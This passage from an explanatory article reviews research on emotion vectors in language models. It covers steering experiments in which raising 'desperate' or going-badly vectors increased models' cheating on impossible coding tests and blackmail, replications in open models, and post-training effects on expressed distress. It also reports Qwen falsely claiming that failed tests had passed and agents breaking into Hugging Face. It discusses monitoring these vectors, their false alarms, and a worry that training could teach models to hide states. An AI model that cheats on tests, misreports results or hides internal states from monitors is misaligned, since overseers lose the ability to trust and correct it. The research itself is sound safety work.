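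Strong steering can also improve a model's behaviour for the wrong reason. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted twice the moderate amount of their vector, Qwen stopped cheating altogether. But in 13 of 20 runs it kept reporting that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. It may have stopped cheating because it could no longer detect failed tests.

The best reply is that the vectors also change in the same direction without steering. In the blackmail and programming experiments, the "desperate" vector rose before the model misbehaved. In Qwen, the going-badly vector rose over the ten steps before a cheat and hardly changed in runs without cheating. Steering shows that such a change can affect what the model does and isn't merely a side effect of a decision it has already made.

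The natural rise in Qwen, however, was only about a tenth of the moderate steering dose. Half that dose, about five times the natural rise, still raised cheating from 41% to 75% on one task, but the effect of a dose as small as the natural rise is unknown. The experiments are good evidence that these vectors can influence behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much of a model's everyday misbehaviour they explain. Testing much smaller doses over many more runs would help.

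### Other models

Anthropic did not release the code or the stories from its study, and nobody outside the company can inspect Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals. Other researchers have therefore rebuilt the method for models with downloadable weights. Hollowell followed it most closely, using 205,200 newly generated stories and Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no post-training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and far fewer stories.

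| Model | Match with human valence ratings | Match with human arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result holds up well. It also appeared in a base model, which supports the claim that the patterns come from pre-training. The figures for the two smaller models are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer gave the best result.

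The evidence for arousal is weaker. Hollowell does not count the result as replicated, even though the figure was almost identical, because the figure depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers. In van der Ben and colleagues' work, the correlation fell to about 0.2 or less when a different model wrote the stories. The vectors seem to depend partly on how the stories portray emotion, and a model that writes every story in the same tone would give researchers little variation to use.

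Hollowell also examined which ordinary texts activated the vectors most in Gemma. Most of the top passages for "desperate" had no relevant emotional content. They contained words such as "don't" and "couldn't", and one was from a patent for a combustion engine. A monitor that flagged high "desperate" activation might therefore raise some false alarms. The vectors for 16 kinds of fear largely responded to the same passages, as if they all detected a racing heart. They still responded more to stories about their own emotion than to ordinary text, so the labels aren't arbitrary, but the labels can suggest finer distinctions than the vectors make.

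These replications concern what the vectors represent. Fewer researchers have tested whether they change behaviour in other models, and the results are mixed:

- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine small models tested. The published figures show how active the target emotion became, which is a much easier test than a change in blackmail or cheating.
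- *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes a reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B that met nine of its eleven criteria, but steering had the opposite effect to the one expected.
- *Under Pressure* (2026) extends the work to impossible coding tasks in two small Qwen models, but its steering test used only four multiple-choice prompts.
- Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found the clearest link with cheating in Qwen. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, their vector was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. In Gemma, it rose before cheating on one set of tasks but not on another.

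Pre-training seems to give many models similar representations of emotions, but their behaviour in a given state varies. A desperate-seeming state therefore does not necessarily lead every model to cheat.

Models also differ in how much emotion they display, and this seems to depend mostly on post-training. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models impossible number puzzles and other questions, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. After seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong expressions of distress, such as "I give up". Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but the figure was below 1% for every other model, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

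The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an openly available model, expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Post-training then made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less so. If Gemma has an outburst and Qwen replies politely, the difference may therefore reflect how the companies post-trained their models more than which one is likelier to do harm. Within one model, an outburst can still be a useful warning. Marks and colleagues cite a report from Google that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing a Pokémon video game, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. This is a correlation, but users could act on such evidence without seeing inside the model.

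### Anthropic's case for some anthropomorphic reasoning

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that attributing human emotions to AI can cause misplaced trust and excessive attachment, but they argue that refusing to do so at all also has risks. When they say that Claude is acting "desperate", they mean a pattern inside the model that they can measure and change, with known effects on blackmail and cheating. An engineer who avoids the word on principle might never think to check whether repeated failure makes a model more likely to cheat.

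This argument works even if Peiris is right about what the vectors represent, because the label "desperate" would still have helped the researchers find a real danger. But the argument supports only the attributions that researchers have tested. The evidence that desperation increases cheating in Claude does not show that Claude resents its users, or that its friendly replies come from a wish to protect them. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that people shouldn't take a model's emotional statements at face value.

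They suggest that companies could monitor a model's emotion vectors while it works and check its actions more closely when desperation or panic rises. The results from Qwen show that this might be difficult. When a cheating run was compared with an honest one, the going-badly vector rose more in the cheating run about 77% of the time. But 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. An alarm based on that level would go off in most honest runs too, so it could at best help a company decide where to look.

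Companies could also train models not to express negative emotions. Anthropic's researchers worry that this would teach a model to hide a state that still affects its behaviour, and that it might then hide other things too. Soligo and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a frustrated and a calm answer to the same question. The share of Gemma's replies with strong frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%, and measurements inside the model suggested that the negative emotions had weakened there too. They still warn that this training might not be enough in a more capable model, where the expression could disappear and the cause remain.

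A simpler precaution is to give models an acceptable way to fail. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had impossible tasks, as Claude and Qwen did in these experiments, although nobody has published measurements of those agents' emotion vectors. An agent that can get credit for reporting that a task is impossible has less reason to cheat, whether its internal state is closer to desperation or to a record of having run out of options.
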